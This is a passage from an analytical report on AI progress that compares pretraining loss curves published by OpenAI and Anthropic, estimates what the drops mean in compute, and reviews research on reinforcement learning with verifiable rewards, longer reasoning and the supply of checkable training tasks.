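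Credit is hardest to divide when none of the ingredients works alone. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that practice problems for reinforcement learning would have been useless before anyone had a training method that could learn from them. Suppose a model's score on a programming test rises from 20% to 60%, but only if the lab has a strong pretrained model, good practice problems and a working RL algorithm. If any one is missing, the score stays at 20%. Removing each in turn would credit each with 40 points, for a total of 120, although the score rose by only 40. Shapley values would give each a third of the gain, so the credits would add up, but each share would understate what a lab would lose without that ingredient, which is all 40 points.

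Even a simple gain can be counted twice if it is labeled as both compute and algorithmic progress. In one of Byrnes's examples, a lab buys more chips, and the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so the share of its capacity that does useful work falls from 60% to 40%. Engineers then get it back to 60%, which makes the cluster 1.5 times as productive and could be called algorithmic progress. But anyone who estimates the lab's compute from the number of chips and a constant 60% has already included that gain, so adding the engineers' work would count it again.

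For a lab deciding what to fund, the value of each change depends on what the lab already has. On the same reading of Patel and Han's figures, adopting the 2025 recipe would have saved a lab with 2019 text a factor of 3.7, but only a factor of 1.25 if it already had the 2025 text.

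## Pretraining loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic

The experiments in the last section used models far smaller than those labs sell. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's large models back to GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Kaplan responded with a loss curve for Anthropic's. Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits to AI development based partly on loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this idea good but weaker than some alternatives.

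### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Most of the exact values below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
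| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

These losses are low because code is repetitive. Once a programmer names a variable, the name appears repeatedly, and an opening bracket needs a closing one. GPT-4o gave the true next token a typical probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra raised that to about 47%.

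The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and o3. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, still had about the same loss, and that the loss began to improve with GPT-5.3. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply a bigger model.

That is probably right about what users noticed, but OpenAI's pretraining methods may still have improved, because a lab can use a more efficient recipe to make a model cheaper instead of better. GPT-4o cost far less to use than the original GPT-4, with about the same loss. OpenAI could also reach a lower loss in early 2025 by running a larger model, as it did with GPT-4.5.

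### Anthropic's curve

The values for Anthropic's models also come from 机器之心. Its article dates the release of Fable 5.2 to September 2026, but the table uses 9 November, the date of Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
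| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss of 0.237 is less than a third of OpenAI's 0.761, but each lab measures loss on its own code, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's models predict code better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

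One company's code may be more repetitive than the other's, which would lower both its loss and the lowest loss any model could reach on it. A difference in units alone could also produce a gap as large as the one between the two tables. If a token of code averages 3.5 characters, a loss of 0.90 per token is the same as 0.26 per character.

A change of unit also rescales the slopes, so the larger yearly fall in OpenAI's loss does not show that OpenAI is improving several times as fast as Anthropic. Readers can still compare when each curve bends and how many times steeper it is after the bend than before, because a change of unit multiplies both slopes by the same number.

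机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026. For released models, the size of the change depends on which date is used for Fable 5.2. The loss fell by 0.063 in the 37 months from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, or about 0.020 a year, and by another 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. That last drop is equivalent to about 0.022 a year with the November date, hardly faster than before, or about 0.031 a year with the September date, one and a half times the earlier rate. The change is clearer if internal models are included, because the loss fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate, from Mythos Preview to the November internal model.

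Even that comparison is slightly unfair, because it includes a model Anthropic hasn't released yet, while the other models are dated by their release. This makes the recent fall look somewhat faster than it was.

### How sharply OpenAI's loss fell

METR researchers fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and estimated from the data where the slope changed. Cotra and Denain put the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit. At the earlier rate, the fitted drop between February and November 2026 would have taken over five years.

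According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times. The same analysis found no comparable jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The ratio depends on how the earlier trend is defined. Nearly all the progress before the break came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the loss then barely changed for almost three years. Between GPT-4 and o3, it fell by only about 0.01 in two years. The loss fell dozens of times as fast in 2026, but that ratio means little because the earlier rate was close to zero.

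Another way to read the chart is to follow only the best model so far. This makes sense for judging what OpenAI could train, since many of its products were deliberately small.

| Stretch | Fall in loss | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 | 0.114 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.115 | 0.067 |

(The top row gives a range because GPT-3.5 had several releases during 2022.) The speed-up is about fourfold measured from GPT-4 and less than twofold measured from GPT-3.5. However, averaging over the time since GPT-4.5 hides how recent the gain is. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so nearly all of the 0.115 came after GPT-5.5, within 2026. The steep fall is clear on any reading of OpenAI's chart, but the sevenfold figure is much less certain.

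The break is dated by a model's release, but a lab may finish pretraining months earlier and may build several products on one pretrained model. Whatever changed at OpenAI could therefore have happened well before February 2026, and several separate improvements could have been released together in one new base model.

### Could the fall be an error of measurement?

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. This makes the average loss noisy, though probably not noisy enough to explain the fall of 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the set had 100,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average would be 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. The real error would be larger because tokens from the same file aren't independent. But all the models are tested on the same code, so an unusually hard file raises every model's loss, and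 much of the noise cancels when models are compared. The fall is more than twenty times the standard error in this example, while the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3 is well within it.

The change of tokenizer is a better reason to doubt the early part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has about twice as many. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this change. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. If o200k produced 3% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 in GPT-4's tokens. Part of the flat stretch would then be due to the new tokenizer, and OpenAI's pretraining would have improved more in 2024 than the chart indicates.

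OpenAI's change of tokenizer can't explain the fall in 2026, because it happened two years earlier. A newer tokenizer could lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without improving prediction only if it split the code into 19% more tokens. Labs have little reason to adopt such a tokenizer, since every extra token takes more compute.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, objects to using code to measure loss. Recent models train with more emphasis on code than older ones did, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on everything else. Raschka considers the share of code in the training mix one of the dull but useful details labs still have to work out. If OpenAI added a late phase of training on code in early 2026, that could explain the timing of the drop in its loss curve.

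Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the choice of text matters. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a mixture of other text, using three datasets of each kind. All the text postdated the models' training data, and he adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and he concluded that Ord's objection doesn't matter much.

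The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a trillion-parameter model predicts everything better than one with 8 billion. The losses would therefore rise and fall together even if newer models had also become somewhat more specialised in code. In a better test, Ivanov predicts capability scores from loss and release date. If loss on code had fallen unusually fast over time, the effect of release date should have changed when he switched from code to web text. It changed little, but the interval around his estimate is wide enough to include a moderate shift, and none of the 19 models is from OpenAI. His results make a large distortion from code less likely but don't rule one out at OpenAI.

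Ivanov's choice of recent text also avoids a problem that a fixed set of code can have. A model trained in 2023 has seen no code that uses a software library released in 2025, so it will predict such code poorly. If OpenAI's set includes code like this, older models will do worse partly because of their age, and the loss will drop whenever the company uses training data with a later end date.

Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible. If Ord is right, something in the measurement or training set-up must have changed in early 2026 without making the models better at prediction in general. In 机器之心's account, Kaplan lists several choices that can make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, such as how the developer reduces the learning rate at the end of training, extra training objectives,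 and test text in an unfamiliar format. If OpenAI dropped one of these choices in early 2026, its loss would fall even if its models had not improved. As an extreme example of loss failing to reflect ability, Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

Anthropic's loss figures help check whether the sevenfold speed-up in OpenAI's chart is an artefact, because Anthropic uses different code and its own tokenizer. Its loss also reached new lows in 2026, which supports the claim that pretraining is still improving. But the loss of its released models fell at most about one and a half times as fast after April 2026 as before, and the loss of its internal models seems to have fallen only twice as fast, so Anthropic's data don't confirm a sevenfold speed-up. OpenAI's chart could still be entirely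 accurate, since the labs may have improved their pretraining at different times.

### What the fall is worth in compute

Estimating how much extra compute the old recipe would need to produce a fall of 0.143 helps show whether that fall is large. In the refitted Chinchilla formula from earlier in the report, reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.178). Applying the formula requires a value for the loss floor, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki himself names this as a problem with the measure. The internal model's loss of 0.732 only sets an upper limit on the floor.

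The table applies the formula to the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4o | Reducible loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.761 | 2.6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.604 | 0.461 | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 12 times |
| 0.6 | 0.304 | 0.161 | 36 times |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 880 times |

These figures reflect both larger training runs and better training methods. The exponent comes from much smaller models trained on web text, and may well be different for code. Even so, the range in the last column is a reason not to convert OpenAI's curve into a yearly efficiency gain, because the same measured fall in loss could represent a modest improvement or an enormous one.

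If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, the reducible loss falls by 36% a year. Starting from GPT-4o, with a floor between 0.3 and 0.6, the loss would fall by between 0.11 and 0.22 in the first year. METR's rate since February 2026 is 0.156, which is within that range. The steep part of the curve may therefore be about what the usual estimates predict, in which case the flat years need explaining instead.

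The most likely explanation for the flat years is that OpenAI was building models that were cheaper to run. It had to serve GPT-4o, o1 and o3 to huge numbers of users, and much of their improvement came after pretraining. If the company then began building its main products on larger base models in 2026, several years of better methods would have appeared in the curve within a few months. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models or the compute used to train them. Raschka has asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would supply the missing compute figures.

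### Two statements about compute

Anthropic has said more about compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress over the past few years has been fast enough to account for most of the growth in capability, so total training compute is now a much poorer guide to what a model can do than its pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

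On the same day, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took much less.

That is a surprisingly small number. By the 6ND rule, Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. A Claude model that used just under 10^26 FLOP had at most 2.6 times as much compute. That difference is too small to explain the gap between Llama 3.1 and a frontier model of 2026, so most of the gap must come from elsewhere. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to Anthropic because Llama 3.1 405B has a reputation for inefficient training, and McCandlish's "most" leaves room for exceptions. Still, his statement is the best public evidence that, at one leading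 lab, bigger training runs are not the main reason for recent gains.

It says nothing about OpenAI, where larger runs could account for much of the fall in loss.

A run of this size also uses less of the available text. By the earlier formula, D = √(r × C/6), a dense model trained with 10^26 FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 58 trillion at 200. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that about 100 trillion different tokens are worth training on, and the run would need all of them only at around 600 tokens per parameter. A lab working at this scale might be short of text on particular subjects, but it wouldn't necessarily have run out of web pages.

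### Why neither statement separates algorithms from data

Forecasters often count better data as "algorithmic progress", so Kaplan's use of the phrase doesn't establish what drives gains. If he counts data too, his statement and Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is data progress could both be true.

McCandlish's statement has a similar limit. Two labs could each start with a recipe that needs 8 × 10^26 FLOP to reach a given loss. If one lab changed only its optimiser and network design, and the other improved only its training text, both could end up reaching that loss with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Their published loss and compute figures would be identical, even though the tenfold gain came entirely from algorithms at one lab and entirely from data at the other.

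Separating the effect of better training methods from that of better data would take crossed runs like those by Patel and Han. Anthropic could do these at a much larger scale than outside researchers can. Even one run with a 2026 recipe on 2023 text, measured on the same held-out code, would be more informative than another point on the curve.

### Compute that a single run leaves out

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Compute use has shifted toward this work and away from the one training run that people usually count.

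A lab that wants to improve its data mix might train a hundred small models on different mixes, each with 1% of the compute of the final run. Together, those tests would use as much compute as the final run, and all but the last might fail. The published figure for the finished model would not account for the compute used in the tests. A rival that learned the winning mix from a departing employee could reach the same loss with the same final run and half the total compute.

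Producing synthetic data can take more compute than training the model. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 60 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and another model of the same size produces half of those tokens by rewriting source pages. By the formula that Roberts and colleagues use, the rewriting takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the training compute. If the rewriter produces eight versions of each page and the lab keeps only the best, the rewriting takes about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, one and a half times the training compute. The lab could leave out this compute and still truthfully say that it trained the model with less than 10^26 FLOP.

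A figure for a distilled model likewise leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it distilled any of its 2026 models from larger ones.

McCandlish's figure therefore limits how much of the capability gains can be attributed to bigger final runs, but not to compute as a whole. Anthropic would surely not have produced the same models with only 10^26 FLOP a year for everything it did.

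### AI as a cause of better methods

AI systems now do part of the research, which may contribute to gains from both algorithms and data. METR examined this with unusual access to the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably caused most of that acceleration.

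The timing fits a fall in pretraining loss in 2026, and the estimated doubling is close to the bend in Anthropic's curve when the curve includes internal models. But METR's figure is for overall capability, which also reflects reinforcement learning, and it concerns Anthropic, while the sharp break in loss is at OpenAI. Research by AI would also have to produce gains by some other means, such as a better optimiser, a cleaner filter or training code that runs faster on the same chips, and each of those belongs in a different row of the first section's table.

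METR had access to much of the evidence needed to separate them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with the training compute used for each. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain unsure how to read it.

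## Studies of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, yet o3 was a much better model. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting the model reason for longer before answering. These methods don't require more web text, but they do depend on a supply of tasks and a way to grade the answers, which could also become scarce.

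### How a model learns from its own attempts

The most studied form is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check each answer. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop. The training program picks a question, and the model writes a group of solutions. A checker scores each solution 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and moves on to another question.

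A popular method called GRPO compares each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the first section's example, the model wrote sixteen solutions to an algebra problem and three were right. The average reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so each right solution has an advantage of +2.08 and each wrong one has −0.48. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, including tokens in steps that contributed nothing. Over many problems, useful steps still become more probable because they appear more often in right solutions than in wrong ones. If all sixteen solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

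The model writes all the solutions it learns from, so the lab needs to supply only questions and a checker. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems. In each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 512 problems. This produced 1.6 million solutions of up to 16,384 tokens each.

### Longer reasoning and inference compute

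A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it has to give the answer to a long sum immediately, it has only one token's worth of calculation to work it out. If it writes out the intermediate results first, it can use them in later steps, and it can catch a mistake and start again. The checker rewards only the final answer, so when longer reasoning leads to more right answers, RL makes longer reasoning more likely without anyone having to write examples of it.

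Microsoft AI tested this with MAI-Thinking-1, which had seen no reasoning traces before RL began. The team first capped answers at 8,000 tokens, since a weak model rarely benefits from more, and then doubled the cap in stages to 128,000. For most of the run, the team also applied a small penalty to long answers, which increased with the share of attempts that solved the problem. An answer half as long as the cap lost 0.10 points if 80% of attempts succeeded, but only about 0.01 if 10% did. This encouraged the model to answer easy problems briefly and think longer about hard ones.

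Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 7 × 10^10 for MAI-Thinking-1. A 128,000-token answer therefore takes at least 256 times as much compute as a 500-token one.

Sampling several answers and taking a majority vote is another way to use inference compute. If a model is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and its errors are independent, a vote among 25 answers is right about 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is right about 15% of the time, so the extra compute lowers accuracy. RL can make inference compute more useful by raising the model's accuracy above 50%.

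### Models with the same loss and different scores

Kaplan's article has the clearest comparison from the labs, between pretraining loss and AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its own lab's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
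| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. For scale, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. A larger base model also helped GPT-4.5, which scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. But o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o without any improvement in loss. Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

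*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3. That is probably right, but these scores can't be used to separate the effect of RL from that of inference compute, because o1 and o3, unlike GPT-4o, reason at length before answering. The effect of other post-training, such as fine-tuning on worked solutions, can't be separated out either. Benchmark questions, like RL tasks, also tend to have answers that are easy to check, so an index built from them may overstate the improvement in work that is hard to grade.

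Anthropic's newer models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an AECI of 175.8. Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss, 0.237, but an AECI of 179.4. Pretraining was improving again by then, so more recent gains have come from both pretraining and post-training.

Ivanov fitted capability scores to base loss and release date to estimate the split for open-weight models. Among models with the same loss, scores on the public index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%).

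The release date stands in for everything that improved apart from base loss, including longer answers, training on the outputs of stronger closed models, and preparation for the benchmarks themselves, so this result doesn't show that RL caused half of all progress. On the other hand, all 19 models already reasoned before answering, so the estimate leaves out the one-off jump that came with reasoning, such as that from GPT-4o to o1. Ivanov warns that his result may not apply to closed models, especially if a cap on loss pushed labs to focus entirely on post-training.

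### Returns to more RL compute

Labs increased RL compute quickly because they started with little. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of pretraining compute, for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

Increases like that require relatively little extra compute only at first. If a lab starts at 3.75% and multiplies RL compute by ten, its total training compute rises by about a third. Another tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5, and RL then uses nearly four times as much compute as pretraining. After that, RL compute can't grow much faster than the lab's supply of chips, so some of the rapid progress from o1 onwards may be hard to repeat.

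Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance changes with RL compute. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, holding out 1,000 of them as a test. The share of test problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute, and C is the RL compute used so far. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A and B are unrelated to the constants in the Chinchilla formula. The best recipe in the study had an A of 0.61 and a B of about 2. The 21% starting rate and 2,000 GPU-hour midpoint are invented for this example.

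| RL compute, in GPU-hours | Problems solved | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% | |
| 2,000 | 41% | 12 points |
| 4,000 | 53% | 12 points |
| 8,000 | 59% | 6 points |
| 16,000 | 60% | 2 points |
| 32,000 | 61% | Under 1 point |

The team fitted the formula to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and its predictions closely matched the second half. This is much better evidence than a good fit to finished runs, but the test covered only a doubling of compute and used new problems of the same kind.

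Among changes in method, calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling the most, from 0.52 to 0.61. By those fits, no amount of compute would get the old method to 0.61. The added precision helps because the software that writes solutions and the software that updates the model round numbers differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for each token. The benefit overlaps with that of other changes, because in the full recipe the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without the more precise calculation. Many other popular adjustments changed how fast the model approached its ceiling but had little effect on how high it was.

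Khatri and colleagues also raised the performance ceiling by increasing the limit on reasoning length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, although the model learned more slowly at first. Starting from a better pretrained model helped too. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. These results fit the labs' recent behaviour, since a lab that improves its base models also gets more from RL.

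Microsoft AI reports a more hopeful pattern for MAI-Thinking-1, whose scores improved log-linearly over thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of training added about the same number of points. This does not rule out a ceiling, because the middle of an S-curve looks the same, as the two 12-point gains in the table show. During the run, Microsoft AI also raised the length limit, fixed numerical problems and replaced the base model with newer versions. Each of these changes could have raised the ceiling before the model reached it. Cheng and colleagues derive both shapes as approximations to the same learning process, and find that how well either predicts later training depends on the tasks and the test.

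Microsoft AI used self-distillation to carry progress over to a newer base model. It fine-tuned the new base model on solutions that the old model had written during RL, and about a million solutions were enough to match the old model's performance. The RL compute had in effect produced a training set, which a lab can reuse without repeating the run.

### How little a grade tells the model

Toby Ord argues in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that RL is a very inefficient way to turn compute into learning. His basic reason is that a grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the solution is.

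By a rough calculation, pretraining provides far more information than RL for the same compute. With a loss of 1.8, each token of web text carries about 2.6 bits that the model didn't predict. In RL, each token takes about 2 operations per parameter to write and another 6 to train on. The compute for a 12,000-token attempt could therefore pretrain a model on 16,000 tokens, which carry about 42,000 bits, while a pass/fail grade on the attempt carries at most one bit. For a million-token programming task, the ratio is around 3.5 million to one. The gap is even wider for very hard problems, because when only 1% of attempts succeed, the average grade carries just 0.08 bits.

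I think this argument is good on how much compute RL needs but a poor guide to how much RL achieves. Most of the bits in web text are useless, such as which of a thousand nouns follows "The", while a grade measures exactly what the lab wants to improve. R1-Zero learned to reason with a small fraction of its pretraining compute, which would be hard to explain if all bits were equally valuable. The argument is stronger for long tasks, where the model works for hours and the lab gets one grade at the end. Ord's essay also describes the scaling of pretraining as having nearly stalled after GPT-4, which is out of date given the falls in loss during 2026.

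### Does RL add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They let each model attempt a problem k times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k. Models trained with RL did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at 128 attempts.

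An invented test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 60% of the time but no longer uses the approach that works on B.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model, average solved | RL model, average solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 4 | 21% | 49% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 50% |

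A base model can reach a correct answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. They also found that base models gave high probability to the solutions written by their RL versions, which suggests that RL had mostly selected from existing behaviour. Distillation had a different effect. A model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned something new from those solutions.

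These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and mostly small RL runs. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would change the result, and suggest that models may need tasks with many rounds of interaction to discover new strategies. Khatri and colleagues describe one longer run, ProRL, which used 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reportedly produced solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can give models new abilities.

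Cheng and colleagues found that RL had opposite effects on the same models, depending on the task and the training data. RL usually raised accuracy on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved in 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised first-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics training problems reversed RL's effect on one programming benchmark.

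They also compared the methods the models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers from each model per question. RL reduced the average number of different methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. On one programming problem, all the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL model's used binary search, which is faster.

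Sixteen answers are too few to prove that this is a new ability, although it looks like one. A base model that used binary search 2% of the time would still have a 72% chance of not using it in any of 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues accept this possibility. In their mathematical model, RL only changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has, and this alone can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a given number of attempts.

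The distinction between learning new abilities and using existing ones more reliably matters less for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the task about once in 27,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time. The model has learned no new step, but a user would reasonably call this a new ability, because the base model had less than a 1% chance of finishing the task even with 256 attempts.

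Studies of how models combine skills give broadly similar results. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that models learn new skills in RL by composing old ones. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) proves that whether RL can teach this depends on the task and the base model together. RL can learn a combination efficiently if getting an intermediate step right already makes a correct final answer clearly more likely. Otherwise, it may settle on a worse method, and in some cases the outcome depends on the quality of the base model.

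The evidence favours Yue and colleagues for short problems and small runs, but nobody outside the labs has done the same test on a frontier model. Even if their conclusion also holds for frontier models, the gains from RL are real. A base model that needs 256 attempts at a problem uses 256 times the inference compute of a single attempt, and someone then has to pick out the right answer. With RL, the lab trains the model once to make that answer likely on the first attempt.

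### Tasks and graders as the next shortage

RL avoids the shortage of web text, but *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) notes that it depends on a large volume of checkable tasks. Unlike web text, more of these tasks become too easy to be useful as the model improves. Once a model solves a problem 99% of the time, there is an 85% chance that sixteen attempts will all be right and teach it nothing. If it solves a problem only 1% of the time, there is the same chance that all sixteen will fail and also teach it nothing. Microsoft AI generates 128 solutions per problem and trains only on problems where 10% to 80% of the solutions are correct.

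In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) say that producing more checkable problems is costly, and propose chaining existing ones together. If a model solves each of two problems 90% of the time, it solves a chain of both about 81% of the time, and a chain of ten about 35% of the time. Problems that have become too easy for a model can therefore be chained into ones hard enough to train on. The method improved reasoning in models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* does the same with environments, the programs that set tasks and check answers. A hundred environments give up to 10,000 ordered pairs, if every output can serve as an input. *ReSyn* has models create the environments.

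With methods like these, a lab can use compute to get more tasks from its existing supply, much as it can get more training text by rewriting web pages. They work best in subjects that already have reliable checkers. Mathematics made up 58.5% of Microsoft AI's collection of science and mathematics problems, compared with 1.9% for biology and 0.7% for economics. A third of the problems started as proofs, which the team had to convert into questions with a checkable answer or discard.

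Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics doesn't reliably improve performance on other tasks, which makes this imbalance matter more. After training on the same mathematics problems, their Qwen and Gemma models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. A lab that wants a model to improve at law or biology probably has to find or build training tasks in those fields.

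Such tasks are expensive. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments. Nobody has published how much of that is spent on RL tasks alone, or how the best performance a model can reach changes as the number of tasks grows. Khatri and colleagues kept the set of problems fixed and left the effect of adding tasks to future work. Until someone measures that effect, the claim that tasks are now the main bottleneck is plausible but unproven.

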